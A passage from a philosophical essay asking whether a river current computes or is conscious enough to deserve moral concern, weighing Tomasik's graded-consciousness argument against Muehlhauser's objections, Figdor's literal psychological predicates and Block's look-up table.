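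Whether the simple computations then dominate the total depends on V, which the formula doesn't determine. If V is zero for a two-state automaton, the automaton adds nothing to the total, whatever its weight. Tomasik allows that V may be tiny for such computations, but he takes seriously the possibility that they outweigh everything else because there are so many of them. This would require all computations to matter at least slightly, which needs a separate argument.

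He also considers treating the weights as probabilities, so that a good interpretation must both be simple and predict what the system does. But he notes that with enough data, the best interpretation of any system may be the laws of physics that govern it. The river would then compute the flow of water, and the original problem would remain.

Weighting has a clear advantage over a strict definition because it lets Tomasik treat reliability and the counterfactual condition as matters of degree. A mapping that fails them gets less weight, but not zero, so he doesn't have to decide between Chalmers and Bishop. The drawback is that the answer depends on choices nobody knows how to make, including which programming language to use in measuring K. Changing the language makes only a modest proportional difference to K for long programs, but it can reverse the order of very short mappings, which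 get nearly all the weight.

### Living with the simple account

Some philosophers keep the simple mapping account and deny that it creates a problem. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, grants that a mapping exists between Hinckfuss's pail and whatever computational architecture the human mind turns out to have. He argues that it doesn't follow that the pail has a mind unless we also assume that implementing the right computation is sufficient for having one, and he rejects that assumption. He says no other science works that way, since biologists have no neat sufficient condition for when a mass of cells is a brain, and geologists have none for tectonic plates.

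According to Schweizer, a system is cognitive because of a broad set of capacities, such as planning, learning and using language, which come in degrees and which it uses in dealing with the world. Computation helps explain these capacities in systems that have them, but a pail of water has none.

A 2024 paper in the journal *Erkenntnis* also leaves the mappings alone but draws on Gottlob Frege's remark about a pile of playing cards. If someone hands us the pile and asks for its number, we can't answer until we know whether they mean cards or packs. The pile is fifty-two cards but one pack, and nobody thinks this makes counting trivial. Similarly, a system computes something only relative to a labelling scheme, a way of grouping its physical states and assigning values to the groups. Take a circuit that puts out 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes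 "and" if we read 5 volts as 1 and 0 volts as 0, but "or" if we swap those labels. Once the scheme is fixed, what the circuit computes is an ordinary empirical question, and engineers and neuroscientists usually have good reasons for choosing one scheme over another.

This seems a sound account of scientific practice, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to base moral concern on computing. An engineer can choose a labelling scheme because it is convenient, but whether a current matters morally can't depend on what is convenient for us. If it matters under one scheme and not under another, we need a reason independent of our own purposes to prefer one of them. Schweizer's version gives even less support for moral concern. He accepts that the current computes everything, and for that reason its computing can't be what gives it a mind.

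### What a current does compute

Under the simple mapping account, a natural current computes everything that a finite automaton without inputs can compute, and so do the riverbank and the bridge above it. Anyone who uses this account to give the river moral standing has to give the same standing to the bank and the bridge.

Chalmers's requirements leave the current with a short list, but not an empty one. It implements automata with one or two states, as almost everything does. It also does some arithmetic in a fairly straightforward sense. In many stretches of river, the amount of stored water is roughly proportional to the outflow, so that storage equals kQ, where Q is the outflow and k is a length of time. The stored water changes by the difference between inflow I and outflow, which over a short interval Δt gives

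Qₜ₊₁ = Qₜ + (Δt/k)(Iₜ − Qₜ)

If k is five hours and Δt is one hour, an inflow that jumps from 10 to 20 cubic metres a second and stays there raises the outflow to 12 after one hour, 13.6 after two and 14.88 after three. The outflow is always a weighted average of past inflows, with recent ones counting most. The mapping is about as simple as possible, since it pairs each flow with the number that measures it.

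This passes the test that the gauge readings failed. If the inflow had jumped to 30, the outflow after an hour would have been 14, and the same formula gives that answer without a new label. The relation holds approximately over a range of flows and breaks down when the river overflows its banks. So a current smooths its input by a standard that doesn't depend on the observer.

We can also divide the river into cells a hundred metres long. The depth in each cell a minute from now depends on the depth now in that cell and its neighbours, which is the kind of structure a combinatorial state automaton has. A hydrologist's computer model has the same structure, so in a sense the river and the model run the same algorithm. The match is worse at smaller scales. Turbulence magnifies small differences, so two eddies that look the same now may look quite different in a minute, and rules based on their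 rough shapes won't be reliable. The computations we can attribute to the current are therefore mostly in its bulk flow, which is the least intricate part of its motion.

Aaronson's test gives much the same result. Access to a river wouldn't reduce the computation a chess program needs, but it can help with questions about water, which is why engineers still build scale models of harbours and spillways. After the Sussex experiment, we can also say that a current mixes the disturbances that reach it and carries traces of them for a while, and that someone with a camera and a trained classifier could make use of this. Water could run any program if it flowed through channels and gates built for the purpose, but a natural current has no such gates and no classifier.

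Smoothing, mixing and a short memory are also common in living bodies. The elastic walls of the large arteries even out the surges from the heart, and the simplest model of this uses the same equation as the stretch of river described above.

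## The argument that simple processes matter a little

Smoothing, mixing and a short memory are a long way from suffering or wanting anything. Tomasik (2014), in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, accepts this, but he argues that the distance is finite and that a finite distance is enough. If he is right, a river current deserves a little moral concern for its own sake, and so does everything else that happens. His argument has five steps:

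1. Consciousness is a concept that we apply to physical processes. It isn't a further ingredient that some of them contain.
2. The concept has no sharp edge.
3. So every physical system fits the concept to some degree, however small.
4. Our moral concern for a system should follow its degree of fit.
5. So every physical process, including a river current, deserves some moral concern.

Tomasik uses "computation" to mean any lawlike change from one condition to another, so every physical process is a computation. His argument therefore doesn't require the current to run any particular program, and he doesn't have to settle the dispute over mappings to make it. But he needs a way to say how closely a process fits the concept of consciousness, and most of the argument's difficulties come from that requirement.

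### Consciousness as a label

Chalmers named the view in step 1 type-A physicalism. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* he separates the "easy" problems, such as how a creature tells things apart and reports its own states, from the "hard" problem of why doing these things comes with any experience. Type-A physicalists deny that there is a hard problem. They think once we have explained what the brain does, nothing is left to explain. Type-B physicalists also believe that experience is a physical process, but they think we can learn which process it is only by observing which ones accompany experience.

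On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik defends the type-A view by comparing consciousness with life. Once biologists have explained how a bacterium feeds, grows and divides, nobody asks why it is also alive, because "alive" is just our word for things that do this. He thinks "conscious" is the same sort of word for a messier set of processes. *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness*, on the same site, gives the example of a rock on a beach that people eat a picnic off. We could know everything about the rock and still disagree about whether to call it a table. Likewise, he thinks that once we know how the water in a river moves, we only have to decide how far to stretch the word "conscious".

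Tomasik's view is quite different from ordinary panpsychism, which Roelofs and Buchanan (2018) describe as the view that all fundamental physical entities are conscious. He doesn't think electrons have a hidden inner nature, and he doesn't build human minds out of tiny ones. He calls his view a kind of poetry. He also doesn't have to decide whether an experience in a river belongs to the molecule, the eddy or the whole river, because he can apply the word "conscious" to all three, based on what each does.

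Many philosophers would reject step 1 of Tomasik's argument. Chalmers thinks that even among physicalist philosophers, most are type B. If they are right, a current's resemblance to a brain could at best be evidence that the current feels something, and would not itself be a small amount of feeling. Tomasik held that sort of view until 2009, when long conversations with his friend Carl Shulman changed his mind. He writes in *My Confusions about the Hard Problem of Consciousness* that he still sometimes feels the old puzzlement.

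Type-B physicalism doesn't guarantee a clear answer about every creature, though. Birch (2022) argues that if it is true, the concept of consciousness is radically indeterminate between a neural property that only mammals have and a much more widespread high-level functional property. There might then be no fact about whether some animals are conscious. But a river has no neurons, and we haven't found anything in a current that resembles the high-level functions of an animal's brain, so the concept can plainly exclude rivers even if it is indeterminate about bees.

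### No sharp edge

Tomasik's case for step 2 starts with the human brain. On one leading theory, a signal becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for memory and speech to use it. But "widely enough" has no natural threshold, and Tomasik expects any other dividing line to have the same problem. If we altered a human brain a little at a time until it no longer worked in the human way, we couldn't use the theory to identify the alteration at which consciousness stopped.

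Tomasik considers some candidates for a sharp line. We could require neurons, which would include most animals and leave out sponges, but neurons are only one way of transmitting information. Someone on an online forum proposed Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. This criterion at least isn't arbitrary, but Tomasik finds it too theoretical and isn't sure which animals would meet it.

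He also argues that we should distrust our confidence that simple things aren't conscious. Suppose we describe someone's brain to a stranger in complete physical detail, but without words like "feeling" or "awareness". The stranger would probably conclude, wrongly, that it was an automaton. So when we read a physical description of a river and feel sure that it isn't conscious, we are relying on a kind of judgment that fails in the one case we can check. This is a fair reason to give that feeling less weight, but not a reason to think the river is conscious, since someone who judged everything to be unconscious would still be right about the things that are.

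Luke Muehlhauser accepts nearly all of the argument so far. He was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that wanted to know which animals its money should help. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, assumes that the boundary of consciousness is fuzzy, like that of "life", rather than sharp, like that of "water". Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* records that he and Tomasik agreed on physicalism and functionalism, and that they thought there is probably no sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems, any more than there is between software that recognizes faces and software that doesn't. Because they share the first two steps of the argument, their conversation is the best available test of the remaining steps.

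### How everything comes to fit a little

Tomasik argues from the vague boundary of consciousness to the view that everything is a little conscious by treating concepts as clusters. He treats each feature that things can have as one dimension of a space with very many dimensions, and each object as a point in that space. Tables lie close together because they tend to be flat, raised and good for eating off, and the middle of their cluster represents the typical table. Conscious beings form another cluster. The nearer an object is to the middle of a cluster, the better it fits the concept.

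A river is far from the center of the consciousness cluster, but no object is infinitely far from it, so Tomasik concludes that every object fits the concept at least slightly. In illustrative figures from Open Philanthropy's notes, a human fits "conscious" at 99 percent and an electron at around 0.01 percent, while a turtle fits "mammal" at 0.1 percent. According to Reducing Suffering, even an atom has a slight "degree of tableness", because atoms and tables both have mass, can form stacks and recoil when hit.

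Tomasik allows exceptions only for concepts that match a strict division in physics, such as matter and antimatter. Muehlhauser remarked that this makes panpsychism an uninformative special case of "pan-everythingism about everything". He meant this as a criticism, but Tomasik has since quoted it as an accurate description of his own view, at least for broad concepts. Tomasik says that if he valued life for its own sake, he would find traces of it in rocks, which have regular structures, shrink with age and "reproduce" when they split.

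### From consciousness to suffering

A trace of consciousness might not matter if nothing could go well or badly for the thing that had it. In an essay about physics on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik replies that "suffering" and "happiness" are graded concepts too, so if the lack of a cutoff means that consciousness is everywhere, suffering is everywhere too. He accepts the name "pansufferingism" for this view. He adds that when we see something mental in simple physics, we usually see a motive, as when a ball "wants" to roll downhill or two electrons "avoid" each other.

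In 2011 Brian Tomasik coined the term "suffering subroutines" for parts of a larger system that we might see as suffering. A subroutine is a section of a computer program that does one job, such as sorting a list, but he uses the word broadly enough to include organs, cells and molecules. It would also include an eddy, which takes in water, does something to it and passes it on.

It is much harder to say whether the eddy suffers or enjoys itself. Reducing Suffering's essay on subroutines gives the example of a program that searches for the shortest route through a network. The program nearly always succeeds, so perhaps it is happy. But it spends almost all its running time without having found the route, so it might be miserable, or it might be encouraged as its best guess steadily improves. The essay compares such systems to a boulder, which is slightly a chair and slightly a table. Adding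 a backrest makes it more of a chair, and adding a tablecloth and salt shakers makes it more of a table. Without such additions, we have little reason to call it one rather than the other.

The example of a river shows how loose these readings are. Tomasik suggests at one point that any net force might show that a particle is dissatisfied with its state. But in steady flow down a straight channel, gravity and friction balance, so there is no net force on the water as a whole. By this standard, the current would be satisfied until it reached a bend, where a net force turns the water.

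Even if a river current suffers to some tiny degree, we have no idea whether a dam would increase or reduce that suffering. Tomasik gives suffering more weight than happiness, so when he can't tell which a simple process contains, he leans towards having fewer such processes. This argument could therefore count against protecting rivers. He says that streams and forests may be restless and never satisfied, and that if so, they might be better off not existing.

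### A concern he feels

Critics have told Tomasik that he pushes a chain of reasoning too far and loses touch with the feelings that gave him his moral views. He agrees that morality should come from what we deeply care about, but he says that he does feel something for simple physical things. His example in Reducing Suffering is a drop of water. He and the droplet are both collections of molecules that respond to influences from their surroundings, and when he keeps this in mind he feels "a fundamental brotherhood of sorts among all physical systems". He says that his extremely small concern for the droplet is a change in his sympathies, not a conclusion he forces himself to accept.

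There is no reason to doubt him, but the feeling has limits. In the same essay, he writes that his heart doesn't fully embrace the case for physics, which seems cold compared with terrible suffering he can identify with. He also told Muehlhauser that he dislikes the idea of this concern dominating all his others, and that part of him would like to care only about complex vertebrates.

Tomasik also can't do much to persuade anyone else by appealing to his feeling, because he grants that it is "completely legitimate" to care about some physical processes and not others. By his standards, someone who accepts the comparison but feels nothing for the droplet hasn't made a mistake.

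### Sea slugs and Ukrainian architecture

Muehlhauser objects that a vague concept can still fail to apply to something altogether. "Furniture" has fuzzy borders, and people can disagree about whether a beanbag or a built-in shelf counts. But an electron isn't even slightly furniture, because it is so far outside those borders that its degree of fit is indistinguishable from zero, at least when deciding what to care about.

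Muehlhauser's other example is a person who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine. Nobody would tell this person that sea slugs are contemporary brutalist Ukrainian buildings "at least a little bit", and that he or she should therefore feel some affection for them. That would be an odd way to use words and to decide what to love. Muehlhauser sees no reason to treat his concern for conscious beings differently.

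Tomasik thinks each relevant feature, such as the ability to learn from rewards or to monitor one's own thoughts, brings a system a little closer to consciousness. Muehlhauser instead thinks a system has no consciousness at all until certain features are present and interact in the right way. Many ordinary concepts work like this. A bicycle wheel on its own isn't even slightly a vehicle that someone can ride to work, although that concept also has debatable cases, such as a bicycle with a badly slipping chain.

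So step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Wealth, for example, comes in degrees, but a stone has none. According to the blog post *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism*, anyone who thinks that science can explain consciousness and that consciousness has no sharp boundary must say either that the concept is hazy or that consciousness is far more common than we thought. The post's author usually says the concept is hazy, and the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't count against that choice.

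### What a table maximizer would do

Tomasik replied that Muehlhauser's point holds for conversation but not for certain decisions. When we talk, we call a thing by the name of the nearest cluster, so nobody calls an electron a table. But an agent whose only aim is to maximize tableness needs a rule for how much an electron counts. If an electron counts for anything above zero, enough electrons will be worth more to the agent than a table.

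He thinks we don't notice this because no one faces such an extreme choice. He imagines a choice between a single table and a universe with so many electrons that writing the number down would require a special notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. He says it is less clear which the agent should choose. An agent that maximizes brutalist Ukrainian buildings might even favour sea slugs if there were enough of them.

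He is right that a maximizer needs a rule, but the rule can give some things a value of zero. An agent that values only things with a raised, flat surface would choose the table over the electrons. It might still want many electrons so it could build tables out of them, which may be why his example seems somewhat persuasive. But it would then value them indirectly, as raw material, in the way we might care about a river because of its fish.

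The table maximizer example shows that if we give simple things any value above zero and add the values up, we can't dismiss those things just because each value is tiny. That makes it more important to have a good reason for giving them any value at all, and the example doesn't provide one.

### One current under two rules

A small calculation shows how much depends on the rule we choose. Tomasik expects agony in the brain to include at least six operations:

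- classifying a stimulus as bad
- reacting against it
- learning to avoid it
- attending to its source
- storing bad memories of it
- acting to escape it, even at some cost

Suppose we score each of the six criteria from 0 to 1, using made-up numbers. A person in agony gets 1 on all six. The current gets, generously, 0.1 for reacting, 0.1 for memory (since a flood leaves marks on the riverbed), and 0 for the rest. For comparison, an imaginary worm gets 0.2 on every criterion, and an object gets 0 on every criterion.

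The distance from the person in agony is

d = √[(1 − x₁)² + ... + (1 − x₆)²]

where x₁ to x₆ are the six scores. For the current this is √(4 × 1² + 2 × 0.9²) = √5.62, or about 2.37.

Under the first rule, the degree of fit at distance d is 10⁻⁴ᵈ, so it falls by a factor of 10,000 for each unit of distance but never reaches zero. This steep fall is consistent with Tomasik's view, since he says he cares vastly more about complex animals than about simple things.

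The second rule starts from the same figure but requires a system to both classify things as bad and act to escape them, at least to some extent. Let m be the lower of the system's scores for these two operations. If m is 0.1 or less, the degree of fit is zero. If m is 0.3 or more, the system keeps the whole figure from the first rule. In between, the share it keeps rises steadily, so a system with an m of 0.2 keeps half.

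| | Distance d | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in agony | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Imaginary worm | 1.96 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| River current | 2.37 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| Object with none of the features | 2.45 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |

Tomasik argues that since physics has no fundamental jumps, our valuations shouldn't jump either. The second rule has no jumps. It gives the worm, a borderline case, a borderline score, and it would give a slightly simpler creature slightly less. Yet it gives the current exactly zero. We can therefore accept his view of continuity without giving the river any moral weight.

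The bottom row shows a weakness in the first rule. An object with none of the six features still scores about half as much as the current. So about half of the current's tiny score is there only because we chose a formula that can't reach zero, regardless of what the water does.

Tomasik would probably say that no physical thing scores exactly zero for any of these features, because "classifying" and "escaping" are vague concepts too, and even electrons avoid one another. But if we raised the current's score for both required operations from 0 to 0.01, it would still get nothing under the second rule, because the minimum is 0.1. He could then ask why the minimum isn't 0.005, or why the first rule has a 4 in it, and there is no good answer to either question. In Reducing Suffering he allows that we may draw a definite boundary around a concept if we don't mind some arbitrariness at the border,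 and a river isn't very near this border.

The current also scores higher under the second rule than it would on Muehlhauser's view. He wants the features to interact in the right way, but under this rule a system could score well for two operations that had no effect on each other.

### Cutting small weights to zero

Open Philanthropy's notes raise the possibility that Tomasik and Muehlhauser nearly agree. If Tomasik's concern falls steeply enough as things get simpler, and he treats anything below some very small amount as zero, his practical views may be much the same as Muehlhauser's. In the example, a cutoff at 10⁻⁹ would exclude the current and keep the worm.

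Tomasik and someone who counts moral weights below a cutoff as zero nearly agree about a single river. Neither would move a boulder for the water's sake. But with ten billion similar currents, applying the cutoff to each one before adding gives a total of zero, while adding first gives about 3.3, the equivalent of more than three people in agony. Tomasik told Muehlhauser that a single electron would never matter in practice but that all the electrons in the universe together might. A cutoff on each electron would rule that out, so he can't accept such a cutoff without giving up the part of his view that has practical consequences.

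A cutoff would also be a sharp line of the kind he objects to, because it would count a process just above 10⁻⁹ and exclude one just below it. He could avoid this by letting the weights shrink gradually to zero, but that rule would be much like the one with the minimum requirement.

Tomasik and Muehlhauser would also respond differently to learning that a river was bigger and more turbulent. Tomasik is inclined to give more weight to complicated systems, and he suggested lines of code or numbers of neurons as very rough measures of how much a system matters, so the river might then rise above his cutoff. Muehlhauser would first want to know what the extra activity was doing.

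### Whether a fact could settle it

The open disagreement is about step 3, whose truth depends on the meaning of "fit". If "fit" means only resemblance, Muehlhauser can accept the step. A current and a brain resemble each other slightly, since both are physical, respond to what reaches them and keep traces of it for a while. He would then reject step 4, because he has no reason to let his concern follow every slight resemblance, just as the lover of brutalism has no reason to be fond of sea slugs.

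Tomasik sometimes uses "fit" in a different sense. Augustine Lee objected that a car can drive but a steering wheel on its own doesn't have a little "drive"-ness. Tomasik calls this a valid point, but answers that we should define consciousness by our ethical feelings, so that a process is conscious to whatever degree we feel moral concern about it. That makes step 4 true by definition. But then we can't know whether a current fits the concept until we have decided whether we care about it, so step 3 can no longer give us a reason to care.

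The argument seems to work only if it shifts between two meanings, using resemblance to establish step 3 and concern to establish step 4. If the meaning stays the same, the argument gives no reason for concern to someone who doesn't already have it. Someone who does feel Tomasik's brotherhood with a water droplet can consistently hold his view, and Muehlhauser's examples don't refute that person's position.

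More facts about rivers would do little to bring Tomasik and Muehlhauser to agreement, because they differ over which rule to use for scoring a current, and measurements only supply the inputs. If hydrologists discovered that currents somehow register damage and work to avoid it, both would presumably raise the current's score. On a type-B view, there might be a further fact about whether the water feels anything, but neither of them thinks such a fact exists.

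Muehlhauser and Tomasik discussed one indirect test, which they thought might provide a small amount of evidence. Muehlhauser treats his moral judgments as guesses about what he would value if he knew more and had longer to think. If Tomasik saw his own judgments the same way, they could agree on a procedure, such as learning many more true facts, and see which way their intuitions moved.

Muehlhauser's zero is also a degree rather than a probability, and he could still be wrong about the rule that produces it. In *Hi, I'm Luke Muehlhauser. AMA about Open Philanthropy's new report on consciousness*, a reader asked Muehlhauser (2017) whether he put the probability of conscious electrons at 0 percent. He didn't say yes, but replied that he had no solution to the general problem of very small probabilities with very large stakes, and that the possibility "does not currently inform my actions".

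## Why a resemblance to minds has to be shown

Someone who rejects Tomasik's argument from degree of fit can still make a more familiar case for the river, which is that it resembles a mind in some way that matters. We reason like this about animals all the time. A dog falls, yelps and limps, much as we might, and we conclude that it is in pain and that someone should help it. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

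1. We value a mental feature F, in the sense that we think F gives whoever has it a claim on our concern.
2. F matters because of some property G.
3. This process has G.
4. So this process deserves concern.

For the dog, F is pain, and G is presumably that pain feels bad to whoever has it. The yelp and the limp are evidence for premise 3, but they can't be G, because an actor can yelp and limp when nothing is wrong.

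People who argue that simple processes could matter morally often skip premise 2. They point out that a river does something minds do, such as keeping traces of the past, and go straight to the conclusion.

### Resemblance is free

A human brain is about three-quarters water, and nerve cells branch, as rivers do. Nobody thinks these resemblances give the river a moral claim on us, and it would be easy to list more like them.

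The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that this is a general problem. Given a river, a brain, a chair and a thunderstorm, we can treat every possible group of them, including none and all four, as a property. That makes 2⁴ = 16 properties. The river and the brain share the 2² = 4 properties that include them both, and every other pair also shares four. With n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. If we count all properties equally, every pair of things is equally similar.

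We can claim that a river resembles a brain more than a chair does only if we give some properties more weight than others. We use G to choose which property to count, and premise 2 to justify that choice.

Choosing G is hard even when we are thinking about people. Muehlhauser discusses Phenumb, a character the philosopher Peter Carruthers invented in 1999. Phenumb is conscious, talks and makes plans, but feels no glow when he succeeds and no regret when he fails, though he still says the goal was worth pursuing. Carruthers thinks we should sympathize with him when he fails, because the main harm in frustration is the thwarted agency, not the feeling. Muehlhauser's first reaction was to agree, but on reflection he leans towards thinking that Phenumb's consciousness doesn't make him a moral patient if none of his experiences feels good or bad.

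Muehlhauser compares Phenumb with real patients who have auto-activation deficit, a condition in which people report almost no emotion or motivation. One spent many days doing nothing without getting bored. Muehlhauser imagines such a patient playing chess because someone has asked her to. She could explain that losing her queen makes checkmate less likely and still feel no disappointment. He suspects that nothing bad happens to her when she loses the queen, and that Carruthers might disagree.

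We can investigate the river without settling this disagreement. If Carruthers is right, we should look in the water for goals and for something that registers their frustration. If Muehlhauser is right, we should look for states that feel good or bad. Either way, we know what to look for, which we wouldn't if we were told only that the river is like a mind.

### A hand on a stove and two protons

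Tomasik compared the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stovetop with the repulsion between two protons that come close together, which occurs because both have a positive charge. He wrote that, at a high level, the same rule describes both: if a certain condition holds, withdraw. He granted that the reflex is astronomically more complicated underneath, but he took the shared rule as further support for denying a sharp boundary between minds and other physical systems.

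The protons don't fit the rule very well. The force between them is

F = ke²/r²

where k is a constant, e is the charge on each proton and r is the distance between them. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, but no distance cuts it to zero. So there is no condition that has to hold before the protons start to repel. A hand will rest on a stovetop at 30 °C and jerk back at 60 °C, and a cook with a hot dish full of dinner can often hold on for the few seconds it takes to reach the table.

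Even if the rule "if a certain condition holds, withdraw" perfectly described how a person pulls away from a hot stove, it would leave out the pain, which is what makes touching the stove bad. The withdrawal reflex runs through the spinal cord and can start before the person feels anything. A jack-in-the-box lid also satisfies the rule if we read "withdraw" loosely.

Tomasik expected people to say that they don't care about unconscious reflexes. He suggested also counting the later effects in the brain, where information about the burn spreads until it is "neurally famous". He thought protons might have a counterpart if their repulsion disturbed many neighboring systems and left traces that physicists could read later. By that standard, floods would also count as famous, since geologists can read their deposits thousands of years afterwards. But the spread of information matters in a brain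 because of what the rest of the brain does with it. Someone who has burned a hand remembers which stove ring was hot and keeps a child away from it. The gravel bar that a flood leaves behind also affects where water flows later, but not in a way that helps the river avoid floods.

### What "prefers" commits us to

Mental verbs can make something seem more like a mind than it is. When we say that a river wants to return to its old bed, the word "wants" brings to mind everything that usually goes with wanting. But the philosopher Carrie Figdor has a serious argument that some such talk is literally true rather than metaphorical.

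Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, starts from how biologists write. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described a cell as "preferring" a slit of a particular width and orientation. Other researchers report that plants and fruit flies decide, and that bacteria communicate linguistically. These statements appear in peer-reviewed papers alongside findings that everyone takes at face value, and Figdor argues that we should treat them the same way unless someone gives a good reason not to.

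Part of Figdor's case comes from linguistics. The meaning of "pirouette" involves a ballet dancer, so a planet can pirouette only in a metaphor, but planets and dancers both literally rotate. If "prefer" applied only to humans, it should work like "pirouette". Figdor argues that common psychological verbs work more like "rotate", and that verbs in general keep their meaning across very different kinds of thing more easily than nouns do.

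Figdor returned to the question in her book *Pieces of Mind*. A review of *Pieces of Mind* lists the four ways she considers reading statements that attribute mental states to things like plants and neurons, which are as nonsense, metaphor, technical language or literal truth. In another review, titled *Pieces of Mind*, Smortchkova says most of us would resist the literal reading because plants and neurons lack the complexity of human agents. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor calls the technical reading the strongest rival to her own literal one, but says its defenders need a principled way to separate the technical use of psychological words from the ordinary use without assuming what they want to prove.

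The technical reading is easiest to state for what neuroscientists call a resonator neuron, which "prefers" inputs at the frequency of its own small oscillations. Its preferred input is simply the one that produces the biggest response. Water has preferences in this sense as well. In a closed pool of length L and depth h, the time a wave takes to slosh to the far end and back is

T = 2L/√(gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pool ten metres long and one metre deep, this is about 6.4 seconds. If we push the water at one end every 6.4 seconds, the waves build up, and if we push every four seconds, they stay small. So if the neuron literally prefers its frequency, it is hard to see why the pool doesn't literally prefer 6.4 seconds. But nobody wrongs the pool by pushing it every four.

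Figdor says explicitly that she isn't joining the panpsychists in applying psychological verbs everywhere. In a talk, she traced people's resistance to her view partly to misplaced moral worries, since we find it harder to mistreat animals once we describe them in psychological terms. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?* (2015) points out that she doesn't think neurons feel delight when they get what they prefer.

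Schwitzgebel is attracted to the idea of no longer dividing things into those with minds and those without. Instead, each mental verb would have its own range. "Meditate" might apply only to humans and a few other species, while "prefer" and "seek" might apply very widely. He describes us as complex patterns whose kin include patterns in coral, in our own organs, in ecosystems and in "swirling eddies". A river current could be our kin in this sense, but that wouldn't give it a moral claim.

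Using the verb "prefer" therefore doesn't establish premise 3. If the word is thin enough to be true of a neuron or a pool, applying it doesn't show that anything goes badly when the preference isn't met. If it has the richer meaning we use for people, someone has to show that this meaning applies. One of Schwitzgebel's readers, Brandon Towl, explained the difference with a dog called Toby, who prefers hamburger but eats his dog food because he expects trouble if he steals from the counter. Toby's preference works together with his beliefs and fears, and we can't explain what a neuron does in that way.

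Nye and Yoldas, in *Artificial Moral Patients*, set a similar requirement for AI systems. They argue that we can owe a system protection from harm only if it has a mind, and that to have a mind it must be a true "intentional system", one that really has beliefs and desires. They also argue that such systems are systematically flexible. A pool that responds most strongly every 6.4 seconds has nothing like this flexibility.

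Labels are just as easy to attach inside a computer. Muehlhauser wrote a program of a few lines that creates a variable called my_pain, repeatedly adds 1 to it, and prints the latest total. He then changed the name to my_pleasure, and then to flibbertygibbets. Apart from the words it prints, the computer does exactly the same thing each time. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) gives a slightly richer example, a program that looks up a private variable called "mood" and chooses "smile" if it finds "happy" and "cry" if it finds "sad". Tomasik wouldn't call this program appreciably conscious, although on a crude reading it reflects on its own emotions.

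### The same outputs from different insides

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without thinking. Its builders have written down every possible conversation up to a certain length, with a good next remark for each. When someone speaks, the machine finds the entry that matches the conversation so far and reads out the reply.

The table would be absurdly large. If there are 1,000 possible remarks at each turn and the machine has to answer ten of them, it needs

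1,000 + 1,000² + ... + 1,000¹⁰ ≈ 10³⁰

rows. But the example is about what would follow if someone built it. Suppose we tell the machine that we are about to break its arm, and it begs us to stop. The plea comes from a row that its builders filled in beforehand, and nothing in the machine connects that row with damage to an arm.

According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Muehlhauser wouldn't care about a giant look-up table that approximated the inputs and outputs of a human brain, even if it used far more computation than a brain does. In his paper, Tomasik is more open to caring about such a table. He contrasts a parochial view, which covers only minds that run algorithms like ours, with a cosmopolitan view that goes by behavior and adaptability and might, at the extreme, include look-up tables.

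The table also meets the counterfactual condition, at least for conversation, because it contains a reply to every remark we might have made instead. So a system can give the right outputs in every circumstance we could test without having the organization that produces those outputs in a person.

People who are impressed by a river are usually responding to a small set of outputs. Water poured into a maze will reach the exit, and so will a rat. The rat tries passages, remembers the dead ends and hurries towards food. The water flows into every passage that slopes away from it, fills the dead ends and leaves by the exit because that is the lowest gap. If we looked only at whether they reached the exit, we would have to put the rat and the water in the same class.

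Muehlhauser's example is a program that plays a Mario video game. Mario dodges bullets, leaps over pits, stamps on some enemies and avoids stamping on those with spiky shells. All this comes from a standard search method called A*, which looks ahead by always extending the route with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the cost of reaching point n and h is an estimate of the cost from there to the goal. Muehlhauser suspects that anyone who studies the method will share his view that the program feels nothing. He may be right, though his suspicion rests on an intuition about simple mechanisms, and someone with Tomasik's sympathies won't share it.

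### Signs that come apart from suffering

Some features accompany suffering in animals without being what makes it bad. Muehlhauser once hurt his ankle while playing a sport and didn't notice for about five seconds. His nerves had already detected the damage, and he thinks a video would have shown him favoring the ankle. But he doubts that those five seconds mattered in the way the pain afterwards did.

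People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia are aware of signals that would normally hurt, but report that they don't mind them. So someone can detect damage, and even be aware of it, without the part of pain that makes it bad.

Memory and pain can also occur separately. Tomasik discusses midazolam, a sedative that doctors use in procedures such as endoscopy. It stops patients from forming memories. In a 2007 survey of doctors in Germany, most endoscopists reported that patients on the drug fought back or that staff had to hold them down. Some patients moaned or screamed, but most remembered nothing afterwards. These patients appear to have been in pain, and if they were, their pain mattered even though it left no memory. Conversely, a riverbank can keep the mark of a flood for a century with no sign that anything suffered.

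Protective movements and memories can still be useful evidence. In animals, such features tend to occur together because animals share ancestors and have nervous systems that connect the features. When an unfamiliar fish rubs an injured lip against the gravel, we have some reason to expect it to have the other features too. A river shares no ancestors with us and has no nerves, so finding one of these features in it gives us almost no reason to expect the others.

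### A learner with two numbers

Learning from punishment seems more likely to matter morally than sloshing or smoothing. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behavior according to numbers, called rewards, that it receives for its actions. A negative reward serves as a punishment.

Tomasik describes a learning program that is about as simple as possible. It stores two numbers, go_left = 3 and go_right = 1, and goes in the direction with the larger number. It goes left and receives a reward of −4, which it adds to go_left, lowering it to −1. Now go_right is larger, so the program goes right next time.

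He notes that this isn't quite how real programs do the arithmetic. A standard method moves the stored value only part of the way towards the latest reward:

new value = old value + α(reward − old value)

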